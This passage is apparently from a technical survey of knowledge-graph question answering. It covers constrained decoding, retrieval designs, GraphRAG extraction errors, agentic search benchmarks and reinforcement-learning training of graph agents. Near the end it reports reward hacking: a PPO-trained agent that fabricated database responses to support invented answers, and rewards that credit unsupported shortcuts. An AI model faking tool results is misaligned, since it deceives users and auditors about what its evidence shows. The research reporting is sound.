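A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) changes that distribution. Before the model writes anything, a program lists all paths from the starting entity up to a fixed length and stores them in a prefix tree, which shows every permitted continuation of a partial path. If $w_{<t}$ is the text of the path so far, the probability of the next token $w_t$ becomes

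$$P'(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \propto P(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[w_{<t}\,w_t \text{ begins a path in } G\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a permitted continuation and 0 otherwise. After "Parasite →", the model can write "directed by" or "country of origin" but not "filmed in", because the four-triple graph has no such relation. After "Parasite → directed by →", it can write only "Bong Joon-ho". Any path it completes must therefore consist of triples in the graph.

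The constraint ensures that a path exists in the graph, but not that it is relevant to the question. It allows "Parasite → country of origin → South Korea" as well as the three-hop path, and the model chooses between them using its own probabilities. A valid path may also satisfy only one of a question's conditions. If someone asks which actor appeared in both *Parasite* and *Snowpiercer*, the path from *Parasite* through "cast member" to Lee Sun-kyun is real, but he was not in *Snowpiercer*. GCR has a second model read several paths and write the final answer. That model could compare paths from both films, but its output is not constrained.

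GCR scored 37.5% on GTSQA in tests by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, below both Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, although all three methods used GPT-4o-mini to write answers. One likely reason is that about 70% of GTSQA's test questions name two or more entities, and a single path from one entity cannot establish all of a question's conditions.

Shrestha and Kim's results show the same limit in a simpler setting. GPT-5-mini chose the relations for each hop in a single call, and an ordinary graph search followed them through MetaQA's film graph, so every answer was an entity reached along real triples. Yet precision was 84% on one-hop questions, 97% on two-hop and 87% on three-hop. The prompt let the model choose two relations per hop, so the search could also return entities along a wrong one. Faulty reference answers probably explain some of the mismatches too, since a much smaller fine-tuned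 planner had almost the same one-hop precision. Shrestha and Kim write that the method eliminates hallucinations entirely, but this is true only of invented triples, since the search can still return wrong answers.

A system can also check each choice after the model has made it. In *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025), the model proposes an entity, a relation and a set of triples at every step, and a program rejects anything that is not in the graph and asks the model again. One test question asks whether any work by the Iranian writer Mahmoud Dowlatabadi shares a genre with the novel *The Makioka Sisters*. The graph lists "short story" as Dowlatabadi's own genre, but it also lists his book *Kelidar* as a novel. GPT-5-mini stopped at the short-story triple, which is in the graph, and wrongly answered "false". Gemini 2.5 Flash went to *Kelidar*, also through real triples, and correctly answered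 "true".

Checked steps may help a model recognize when it lacks evidence. On 200 true-or-false questions about obscure entities, ARK-V1 with GPT-5-mini gave a definite answer to 77% and was right on 94.8% of those. It scored 73% when abstentions were counted as errors. OpenAI's o1, without the graph, scored 67% but almost never abstained.

### When the question and the graph use different words

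People rarely phrase questions in a graph's vocabulary. Yu and colleagues give the example of someone asking which airport to fly into for Rome. A planner that lacks Freebase's relation names may look for one called "fly into", but Freebase records the fact under `location.location.nearby_airports`. They call it schema hallucination when a model invents a relation that sounds right but isn't in the graph. The invented relation appears in the search plan rather than the answer, and the search usually returns nothing.

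Small models often write formal queries that return no results. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write SPARQL queries for Wikidata, but its queries still returned no answer for 28.7% of the questions in WikiWebQuestions and 61.8% of those in LC-QuAD 2.0, a larger set of complex questions. Some of these queries had syntactic or structural errors, so mismatched names explain only part of the failures.

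STEM translates the question in two stages, with a separate fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for each. The first model rewrites the question as simple statements with placeholders for unknown entities. For the Parasite question, these might be "Parasite was directed by [ENT1]", "[ENT1] was born in [ENT2]" and "[ENT2] is contained by [ENT3]". The second model turns each statement into a triple with Freebase's relation names:

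- (Parasite, `film.film.directed_by`, [ENT1])
- ([ENT1], `people.person.place_of_birth`, [ENT2])
- ([ENT2], `location.location.containedby`, [ENT3])

Together the triples form a small pattern, and STEM searches the graph for a part that resembles it. The match need not be exact, because STEM converts the planned triple and each candidate into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares those. It also generates up to four different plans, in case one uses the wrong structure.

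The translation has a large effect on accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced the two trained models with GPT-4o and a few examples, Hit@1 fell from 74.1% to 50.4% on ComplexWebQuestions and from 90.9% to 83.1% on WebQSP. A strong general model evidently doesn't make up for a lack of training on Freebase's relations. However, STEM needs such training for every graph, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer to graphs or relation types outside the training data.

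Step-by-step search mostly avoids the naming problem by showing the model the names that exist in the graph. Shrestha and Kim avoided it more simply by listing all nine of MetaQA's relations in the prompt. Freebase and Wikidata have thousands of relations, so the list would be much longer and choosing from it would be harder.

### Connected structure and relevant content

A retriever that selects triples only by their resemblance to the question can miss the links between them. The name "Daegu" doesn't resemble the Parasite question, but the path from Bong to South Korea goes through it. A retriever that must return a connected piece of the graph can keep Daegu as a link, but it may also fill its limited space with well-connected triples that don't contain the answer.

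Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025), in *DAGR*, measured this trade-off. Their system splits a question into sub-questions and retrieves a small subgraph for each. Asking only "Which country is that city in?" could match a triple about any city, so the system adds the previous answer to the sub-question and also compares candidates with the whole question. It scores a node or relation with embedding $z$ by

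$$s(z) = \alpha \cos(z, z_q) + (1-\alpha)\cos(z, z_Q),$$

where $z_q$ represents the sub-question with the previous answer, $z_Q$ represents the whole question, and cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. An algorithm then selects a connected subgraph that contains as many high-scoring elements as possible for its size. It can include a low-scoring node like Daegu if that node joins two useful parts. Finally, the system merges the subgraphs.

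More weight on the whole question produced denser and better-connected graphs, while more weight on the sub-questions produced graphs that contained the answer more often. Accuracy was best when $\alpha$ was between 0.4 and 0.8, and Six and colleagues chose 0.7. Their formula and text are inconsistent about whether a higher $\alpha$ favors the whole question or the sub-questions, so it is unclear which gets the 0.7. Splitting questions improved results modestly. With LLaMA-2-7B writing the answers, Hit@1 on ComplexWebQuestions was 54.9%, compared with 52.1% for a similar system that retrieves a single subgraph.

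STEM combines structure and content by adding 0.5 to the similarity score of any triple in a region that a graph neural network marks as probably relevant to the whole question. For a question about the European Union country whose capital is Brussels, STEM planned to look for a country "contained by" the European Union, but the graph records Belgium as one of the Union's founders. The bonus raised that triple's score from 0.64 to 1.14, and STEM selected it. The answer was right, but being a founder isn't the same as being a member, and the graph would have no such triple for Spain, which joined later.

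Removing this guidance cut evidence coverage on ComplexWebQuestions from 70.4% to 59.8%. But marking more than about four entities per planned triple generally lowered accuracy, probably because the region then included too much irrelevant information.

A retriever must also decide how many matches to keep. STEM keeps only the best match if it expects one answer, and every match above a threshold if it expects several. Always keeping the best match reduced F1 on WebQSP from 76.2 to 60.8, because lists of answers were incomplete. Always using the threshold raised F1 to 78.5 but lowered Hit@1 from 90.9% to 89.4%. On ComplexWebQuestions, always using the threshold improved both scores slightly, so switching between the two methods mainly saves time. The threshold search took about eight seconds per question, and the best-match search took four to five.

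Even with these measures, a system can answer correctly without valid evidence. STEM did this on 7.3% of WebQSP questions, which is about 8% of its correct answers. Yu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the answering model's memory.

### What each design costs

With $K$ paths and $L$ rounds, Think-on-Graph needs about $K$ model calls per round to prune relations, $K$ to prune entities and one to check the evidence. One more call generates the final answer, for a total of roughly $L(2K+1)+1$ calls, or 22 for three paths and three rounds. SubgraphRAG and GNN-RAG each make one language-model call because small networks do the retrieval. RoG adds a planning step, so the computation it needs depends on the number of plans it generates, not the number of entities it visits.

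Published call counts vary with the model and question set. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) reports the same averages for Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph as Six and colleagues did a year earlier, so its figures probably come from older runs with GPT-3.5. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) reports new counts for GPT-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues measured Think-on-Graph with GPT-5-mini and compared it with pasting a small subgraph into the prompt.

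| System | Model | Question set | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | Probably GPT-3.5 | WebQSP | 15.9 | 6,031 | 988 |
| Plan-on-Graph | Probably GPT-3.5 | WebQSP | 9.0 | 5,235 | 283 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4.1-mini | QALD-10 | 15.3 | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4.1-mini | QALD-10 | 11.8 | – | – |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-5-mini | WikiWebQuestions | 9.7 | 6,141 | 6,972 |
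| Subgraph in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | WikiWebQuestions | 1.0 | 436 | 704 |

The GPT-5-mini run needed fewer calls, partly because Think-on-Graph searched only a small subgraph. But each call produced about 720 output tokens, compared with about 62 in the older run. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, and most of the extra tokens are probably text it writes before each decision. Call counts from 2024 therefore understate how much computation step-by-step search takes with such models.

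Newer designs reduce calls to the language model by giving more of the search to ordinary programs. *Foresight-over-Graph* expands and filters the graph without the model and calls it about once per round, averaging 2.3 calls and 2,086 tokens on WebQSP. Chain-of-Relations averages 5.5 calls on QALD-10. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) found that Plan-on-Graph used more calls and tokens as facts were removed from the graph, because it keeps reflecting and trying again.

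The number of model calls only roughly indicates how long a question takes. STEM makes up to eight calls to its two small models and one to the answering model, but it took 5.4 seconds per question on ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 14.1 for Plan-on-Graph. RoG took 4.3 seconds and GNN-RAG 3.8. Planning can cost less than asking a model to answer unaided, because a plan is short. On three-hop MetaQA questions, Shrestha and Kim paid about 0.036 cents per question for GPT-5-mini's plans and 0.070 cents for its unaided answers.

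### Which design works best now

The scores that made these systems known in 2023 and 2024 are little help in choosing one today, because much of the difference between them comes from the language model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o without any graph scored 59.4% on ComplexWebQuestions when told to reason step by step, while Think-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 scored 57.6%. Changing RoG's answering model from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4o, with the same retrieval, raised its score from 61.4% to 69.6%.

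The most informative comparison using a newer model is still Cattaneo and colleagues' test on GTSQA. GPT-5-mini wrote every answer, and SubgraphRAG came well ahead of RoG, which came well ahead of Think-on-Graph. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from August 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might prune better and be less likely to stop too early, which would help step-by-step search most.

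Wu and colleagues also found that Think-on-Graph performed poorly with GPT-5-mini. Its F1 was 43.8 on WikiWebQuestions and 32.0 on LC-QuAD 2.0, compared with 67.9 and 66.9 when the model simply read the subgraph. They built each subgraph around the triples that the question needed, so the comparison did not test retrieval, but it does suggest that Think-on-Graph can lose an answer even when most of the searching is already done. They observed that agents of this kind often went over the same relations repeatedly.

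The October 2026 comparison by Sun, Zhao and colleagues covers more designs, but with weaker models that differ between systems. The table gives Hit@1.

| System | Answering model | WikiWebQuestions | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 10.2% |
| No graph | GPT-4o-mini | 68.1% | 16.5% |
| RoG | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 42.5% |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 triples | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 45.9% |
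| GCR | GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 37.5% |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 72.8% | 42.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 71.9% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o-mini already answers most questions in WikiWebQuestions correctly without the graph, so the graph adds less than five points. The differences between designs are clearer on GTSQA, where SubgraphRAG, even with the weaker Qwen model, outscores every design except agents trained by reinforcement learning. Those agents, which use models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, score 47.7% to 50.5%.

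When a graph has plenty of training questions, scoring triples in one pass currently takes less compute and is more accurate than prompting a model to search step by step, but many graphs have no training questions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues left RoG, SubgraphRAG and GCR out of their QALD-10 tests because QALD-10 has too few training questions to fine-tune them. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph could run on it because they need no training.

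## Graphs built from text, and their value to a model that can search repeatedly

Most organizations have many documents but no curated knowledge graph. A program can extract a graph from the documents, and retrieval from such a graph is called GraphRAG. Extraction takes time and money before anyone asks a question, and it introduces errors. The graph may be unnecessary if the model can search the original documents several times.

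### From documents to a graph

Systems differ in detail, but most follow roughly the steps described by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAPHSEARCH*, and by Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?* Suppose the whole collection consists of two sentences:

> Bong Joon-ho, who studied in Seoul, directed the 2019 film Parasite. Charles Band, who was born in Los Angeles, directed the 1982 film Parasite.

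1. A program splits the documents into chunks. Here, each sentence could be a chunk.
2. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations it finds, often with a short description of each.
3. The program merges entries that seem to name the same entity, and it standardizes the relations, so that "directed" and "was the director of" become one.
4. It links each entity to the chunks that mention it. Microsoft's GraphRAG also looks for groups of closely connected entities and has a language model write summaries of each group.
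5. When a question arrives, the system finds matching entities or chunks, follows their links, and gives the model the triples, summaries or original text that it reaches. HippoRAG 2 ranks passages with a random walk through the graph that keeps returning to the entities in the question.

From the two sentences, a careful extractor would produce four triples:

- (Parasite (2019), directed by, Bong Joon-ho)
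- (Bong Joon-ho, studied in, Seoul)
- (Parasite (1982), directed by, Charles Band)
- (Charles Band, place of birth, Los Angeles)

### How a misreading becomes a fact

Suppose the extractor misreads the first sentence and writes (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Seoul). Bong was born in Daegu, but a model that looks up the director's birthplace will answer "Seoul", and the retrieved triples will support it. A test question that asks only for the country would not reveal the error, because the answer is still South Korea.

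Or suppose the program merges the two films because they share a title. The graph now has one film with two directors and no record of who directed which film. A search for the birthplace of the 2019 film's director can then return Los Angeles, where Charles Band was born. If the system also writes summaries, one may state that Bong and Band directed the film together. The model then has a triple and a summary that agree, but both come from the same bad merge.

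Merging too little also causes problems. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes trading records in which one firm appears as both "CFH" and "CFH Clearing". If the program keeps these as separate nodes, a search that starts from one will miss facts attached to the other.

Real extractors make mistakes much like the invented ones above. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reviews 50 errors by hand, including one in which the model labelled the link between Mozart and Salzburg "notable work" instead of "place of birth". In others, it reversed a relation, so that a part contained the whole. *GraphMERT* (2025) also reports systematic reversals in graphs of medical knowledge, and finds that a language model relied heavily on its background knowledge when extracting triples. A triple that seems to come from a document may therefore come from the model's memory,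 which weakens one of the main reasons for building a graph.

A triple can also be false because it omits a qualification in the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues imagine a document that permits a bank to make high-leverage trades in a region if daily volatility stays below 2%. The extractor may keep (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) and drop the condition. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which extraction records hypotheses and dated statements as established facts.

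*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found that only 2.4% of the 6,014 triples a language model extracted for 100 research tasks were faulty. Most of the faulty triples were loosely related to the evidence but not stated in it, and 0.65% of all triples had no basis in the evidence. At that 2.4% rate, if errors were independent, about 7% of three-hop paths would contain a faulty triple. The rate also doesn't count information the extractor failed to record.

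*LinearRAG* (2025) and *MemGraphRAG* (2026) both attribute many errors to extracting information from each chunk separately without checking whether the results agree. In MemGraphRAG's test on medical questions, removing the 40% of triples with the rarest types of entity and relation slightly raised accuracy. LinearRAG avoids errors in extracted relations by not extracting any, and instead links entities to the sentences and passages that mention them.

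A2RAG keeps the relations but uses the graph mainly as a guide to the documents. It searches nearby triples first, and if they are insufficient, it uses the graph to find relevant passages and reads those. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested how well this works with an incomplete graph by deleting 40% of the nodes in a graph for 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The share of needed evidence among the top five results fell from 67.5% to 44.5% for LightRAG, which depends more on the graph, and from 73.6% to 59.7% for A2RAG. Ordinary text search found 58.0%, so the damaged graph added very little to A2RAG's results. The test covered only missing facts, and false ones might do more harm because they can send the search to the wrong passages.

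### The case for a graph and the case for searching again

Text search usually ranks each passage separately by comparing embeddings, so it can miss the passage about Bong's birthplace, just as a retriever that scores triples one by one can. Supporters of GraphRAG argue that questions like this need explicit links between documents, which let a single retrieval collect the whole path.

The opposing argument is that a model can make these connections as it searches, using the results of one search to write the next. Each step requires another search, but nobody has to build or update a graph, and the model reads the original wording with its dates and conditions intact. This works only if the model reliably chooses a good next search. Building a graph is worthwhile only if it is accurate and enough people use it.

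### GraphSearch: repeated search with a graph

The two approaches can also work together. Yang and colleagues' GraphSearch adds a fixed sequence of prompts to an existing GraphRAG system. The model splits the question into sub-questions, condenses what each search returns, and inserts earlier answers into later sub-questions. It then drafts a line of reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports it. If evidence is missing, it writes more queries.

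Each search has two channels, one for text and one for graph triples. One example asks how many times plague occurred in the place where the creator of *The Worship of Venus* died. In the text channel, the model searches for passages about the painter, his place of death and the history of plague there. In the graph channel, it looks for a path from the painting to its creator, then to his place of death, and then to plague.

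Yang and colleagues tested GraphSearch with Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA and two similar datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scores below are the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer. LightRAG and PathRAG are GraphRAG systems that retrieve once unless GraphSearch is added.

| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 33.7 | 12.3 | 48.3 |
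| Text search, once | 72.0 | 40.0 | 72.3 |
| LightRAG | 73.0 | 35.0 | 81.7 |
| PathRAG | 79.0 | 46.3 | 77.0 |
| GraphSearch with LightRAG | 79.0 | 51.0 | 85.0 |
| GraphSearch with PathRAG | 82.0 | 55.3 | 88.7 |

On MuSiQue, PathRAG scored 6.3 points more than text search, and repeated search added another 9.0. These results don't show how well repeated search would work on text alone. Yang and colleagues found that, in existing GraphRAG systems, adding retrieved graph data to the retrieved text helped the model only marginally.

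### RAGSearch: the same agents with and without graphs

In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (April 2026), Fan, Xue and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their benchmark, RAGSearch, connects agents either to ordinary text search or to one of five structured indexes: Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG, HyperGraphRAG (whose links can join more than two entities) and RAPTOR (a tree of summaries). They used GPT-4o-mini for the steps in building the indexes that required a language model.

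The agents were Search-o1, GraphSearch, and two trained with reinforcement learning (Search-R1 for text and Graph-R1 for graphs). A system that searched only once served as a baseline. In the main comparison, all of them used Qwen2.5-7B.

Three of the six question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) contain general questions that mostly need one passage. The others are HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows the average score for each group of three. An output again counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The graph figures use the best of the five indexes for each question set, which favors graphs somewhat.

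| Agent | General: text | General: graph | Several documents: text | Several documents: graph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 45.8 | 46.3 | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 54.4 | 59.5 | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 | 48.6 | 49.7 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated search partly makes up for the lack of a graph. They report that the gap between graph and text scores on questions that need several documents narrowed from 27.2 points to 26.6. But the second figure averages the results for Search-o1 and GraphSearch. With Search-o1, the gap shrank because the graph score fell while the text score barely changed. With GraphSearch, the gap grew because both scores rose but the graph score rose more. The main results therefore give little support to the idea that an agent can rebuild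 the missing links from text.

Larger models narrowed the gap more clearly. Across four question sets, the gap was 14.7 points for trained agents with 3 billion parameters and 9.8 for those with 7 billion. For Search-o1, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the gap only from 7.8 to 7.2 points, and on MuSiQue the gap widened from 19.8 to 23.4. Even the largest of these models is far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, which may choose their searches much better.

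The comparison is also seriously flawed because text search covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs covered only the passages supplied with each question. In the three sets that need several documents, those passages normally include the evidence, so the graph systems searched a much smaller and more relevant collection. Yang and colleagues, who probably used the same documents for text and graphs, found that the best graph system with a single retrieval beat text search by 6 to 9 points, compared with about 27 in RAGSearch. Their model was larger, which may explain part of the difference.

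The smaller collection may not explain everything. On HotpotQA, Fan and colleagues report that Search-o1 retrieved the needed documents about as often from text (79.4%) as from the HippoRAG 2 graph (80.3%), but it scored 33.7 with text and 42.4 with the graph. Its scores also varied less from run to run with the graph.

Search-o1's advantage from a graph on HotpotQA drops from 9.0 points to 2.5 when measured by word-level F1, but on MuSiQue it stays close to 20, so the case for a graph is strongest on the hardest set. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) argues that HotpotQA is a poor test of graph structure because of how its questions and source texts were constructed.

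For general questions, a graph's small advantage has to be weighed against the time and money needed to build it. Construction took 0.7 to 1.7 hours per million tokens of text. Model fees for the same amount of text were zero for LinearRAG, $2.85 for HippoRAG 2 and $13.19 for Microsoft's GraphRAG. At those rates, building a graph from 300 million tokens would cost about $860 with HippoRAG 2 and nearly $4,000 with Microsoft's system, and updating it when documents change would add to that. Microsoft's system also returned an average of 22,160 tokens per retrieval, nearly seven times as many as HippoRAG 2. Fan and colleagues recommend text search for general questions, and graphs for complex ones when the initial cost is spread over enough queries.

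### Which tools an agent actually uses

Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a study for a workshop at the 2026 VLDB database conference. They gave it 510 questions from MoNaCo, a set of human-written questions that can take dozens of Wikipedia articles to answer. Answering one of them requires listing every battle between the English and the Dutch in three wars, with the victor of each. Neo4j, a graph database company, funded the study.

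In the first setup, the agent could search only for chunks of about 500 characters. In the second, it could also search article titles, list an article's sections, read the ones it chose, and follow links between articles. In the third, it had no search tools. The graph in the second setup records how documents are organized and linked, but contains no extracted facts. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judged the answers. The table gives approximate counts, based on medians from three runs.

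| Search tools | Fully correct | Incomplete, nothing false | At least one false claim | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk search | 59 | 32 | 49 | 362 |
| Chunk search and document graph | 145 | 59 | 131 | 175 |
| None | 174 | 86 | 216 | 34 |

The agent gave about 40% fewer answers with false claims when it used the document graph than when it had no tools. It gave more than twice as many such answers with the graph as with chunk search, because it answered far more questions. False claims appeared in 39% of its answers with the graph and 35% with chunk search.

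Neo4j gives a more flattering account of the study on its website, where Webber writes in *Independent study* that GraphRAG makes agents 80% more truthful than vector search alone. The figure compares scores of 63 and 35, calculated by adding points for correct answers and subtracting points for false ones. Under the study's stricter scoring, which also penalizes incomplete answers, chunk search did better (−31 against −49).

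The agent hardly used the links between articles and never used the tool that finds the shortest path between two of them. It relied mostly on title search, section lists and the text of chosen sections. The benefit therefore seems to have come from a better way to read documents, which a system could provide without a graph database.

In other work on text search, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an agent command-line tools for searching raw files, such as grep, which finds exact words or patterns, and lets it open the text around each match. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, 2026) found that grep generally gave more accurate answers than vector search on conversation data, although scores depended heavily on the software that ran the agent. Sen did not test graphs, but the result suggests that RAGSearch, which used vector search, may understate what an agent can do with plain text.

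### How much structure is worth building

*How Much Structure Should Agentic Graph Memory Build for Text Retrieval?* (Kashyap, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026), by an IBM team at the same workshop, compares a full graph of entities, events and general concepts with a lighter one containing only entities, their relations and links to passages. On 250 MuSiQue questions, with the same retrieval method and the same 70-billion-parameter model writing the answers, the lighter graph scored an F1 of 49.9 and the full graph 44.6. The lighter graph used 3.2 million tokens in total, compared with 42.3 million for the full graph.

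They also tested an approach without a graph. A language model rewrote the documents as a wiki, and the same 70-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 when it answered from articles returned by a keyword search. Letting a model choose among index pages and follow links between articles raised the score only to 39.1 and used about 18 times as many tokens. Because the wiki was a rewrite of the sources, this was not quite a test of searching the original text.

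Questions that required long chains of hops remained difficult even with the light graph. On a larger set of 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with an improved extraction prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers, F1 was 66.1 on two-hop questions and 35.2 on four-hop questions.

Chen and colleagues tested a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on questions about genes, drugs and diseases, giving it the same documents with and without a graph. With document search alone, the agent ranked a correct entity first on 68.8% of questions. Adding a tool for searching a curated medical graph lowered this to 60.6% and raised average token use from 237,000 to 466,000 per question. A more compact format for the triples and a higher limit on retrieved paths brought the graph agent up to 64.2%. The percentages imply a test set of about 109 questions, so the original drop was roughly nine answers.

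With only one search, a graph extracted from the documents did worse than the documents alone (56.0% against 61.5%). The highest score in the study, 69.7%, also came from a single search. For that test, Chen and colleagues added each entity's direct relations from the curated graph, as text, to the end of its document.

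## Training models to search a graph by reinforcement learning

Prompted models often search a graph badly. On GTSQA, for example, both Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph missed most of the needed triples. Reinforcement learning trains the model to search. The model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The results depend heavily on what the program scores. An outcome reward gives credit for the result of a run, usually a final answer that matches the reference. A process reward gives credit for intermediate steps, such as a valid query or a query that returns a needed triple.

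### Group relative policy optimization

Most graph agents of this kind learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. The model produces a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question, and a program gives trajectory $i$ a reward $R_i$. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average. In *GTA-RAG* (2026), which applies GRPO to search over a graph of documents, it is

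$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the probability of the words the model wrote in that trajectory. If it is negative, the update lowers it. Two limits keep the changes small. GRPO caps how much one update can gain from changing a probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.

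Suppose a model makes four runs on the Parasite question. One follows the full path and answers "South Korea". One takes the country-of-origin shortcut and also answers "South Korea". The other two answer "Japan". If the reward depends only on the answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the shortcut as much as the full path.

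If all four runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens most often early in training, when a model that can't yet use the search tool may fail every attempt.

### KG-R1 and credit for each turn

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* applies GRPO to an agent called KG-R1. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then either a query or a final answer. It has four query functions:

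- `get_tail_relations` lists the relations that lead out of an entity.
- `get_head_relations` lists the relations that lead into it.
- `get_tail_entities` follows a named relation outward.
- `get_head_entities` follows a named relation backward.

For the Parasite question, the model would list the film's relations, choose "directed by" and follow it to Bong Joon-ho. Listing relations before each of the three hops would take six queries, but KG-R1 allows only five turns, so the model would have to guess some relation names. The limit matters less on WebQSP, whose questions need fewer hops. When a query fails, the server returns an error message giving the reason, for example that the entity "Barack Obamaa" is not in the graph.

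KG-R1 combines both types of reward. In each turn, the model can earn 0.5 for well-formed output and 0.5 for a valid query that returns something. The last turn can also earn 0.5 for a correctly formatted answer. The whole run can earn 1 for a correct answer and 1 if a reference answer appeared anywhere in the query results. Each turn $t$ then gets the return

$$G_t = r_t^{\text{turn}} + \lambda R^{\text{global}},$$

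where $r_t^{\text{turn}}$ is the turn's own reward, $R^{\text{global}}$ is the reward for the run and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. KG-R1 applies the GRPO formula to these returns, comparing every turn in all the runs on a question. A failed query in a successful run therefore gets less credit than the successful queries around it. However, these rewards cover only correct and reached answers. The Parasite shortcut would earn full marks, because nothing in the reward depends on whether the triples support the answer.

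In the KG-R1 experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained separately on two Freebase question sets nearly matched the best result from prompting a model almost 80 times as large. That result came from ReKnoS, which groups similar relations so a model can consider many at once. The scores below are Hit@1.

| System | Model | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 46.3% |
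| Think-on-Graph | Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| ReKnoS | Qwen3-235B | 84.7% | 65.6% |
| KG-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.8% | 65.3% |

KG-R1 generated about 310 tokens per question, roughly half as many as ReKnoS with the larger model. But it searched only a small graph extracted from Freebase for each question. Its developers built this graph by expanding two hops from the question's entities and from the correct answers, so the search space already included the answer's neighbourhood.

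KG-R1 also relied partly on memory. On ComplexWebQuestions, it answered 65.3% of questions correctly, but its query results contained a reference answer for only 52.1%. So at least a fifth of its correct answers never appeared in the query results. On WebQSP, the share was at least 6%.

#### Transfer to other graphs

The four functions work on any graph of triples, so KG-R1 can use a different graph without retraining. After training on WebQSP, KG-R1 averaged 77.5% on four other question sets, compared with 76.0% for the best prompted system, Plan-on-Graph with Qwen3-235B.

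The scores behind this average vary widely. More than two-thirds of the questions come from T-REx, a set of simple questions about Wikidata facts, where KG-R1 scored 83.4%. On QALD-10, which also uses Wikidata, it scored 42.0%, while Think-on-Graph scored between 51.0% and 59.7% depending on the model. The KG-R1 paper reports especially large gains on Wikidata, but this is true only of T-REx.

One trajectory from T-REx shows how habits from Freebase can persist on Wikidata. When asked what Solberg is an instance of, KG-R1 followed Wikidata's relation P282, which gives a name's writing system. It then mistook P282 for the Freebase relation `type.object.name` and included "Latin script" in its answers.

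#### Which parts of the reward matter

Removing all the rewards for individual turns lowered accuracy by about 13 points on both training sets. Removing the reward for reaching the answer lowered accuracy less (by 4.0 points on WebQSP and 2.7 on ComplexWebQuestions), but it cut the share of WebQSP questions on which the graph returned a correct answer from 77.5% to 65.4%. A larger model with 7 billion parameters did no better on WebQSP and only 0.5 points better on ComplexWebQuestions.

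KG-R1 was less accurate when trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model to estimate how well a run is going. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% on WebQSP and 35.7% on ComplexWebQuestions. The PPO training also left out the turn rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The PPO agent learned to invent query results. When asked who directed *Inception*, it wrote a fake graph response that listed Barack Obama and Elon Musk alongside Christopher Nolan, then named them as co-directors in its answer. Because the text of the run appears to support every name, an audit also needs to check the database's own log of what it returned.

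### Rise and collapse on a bare interface

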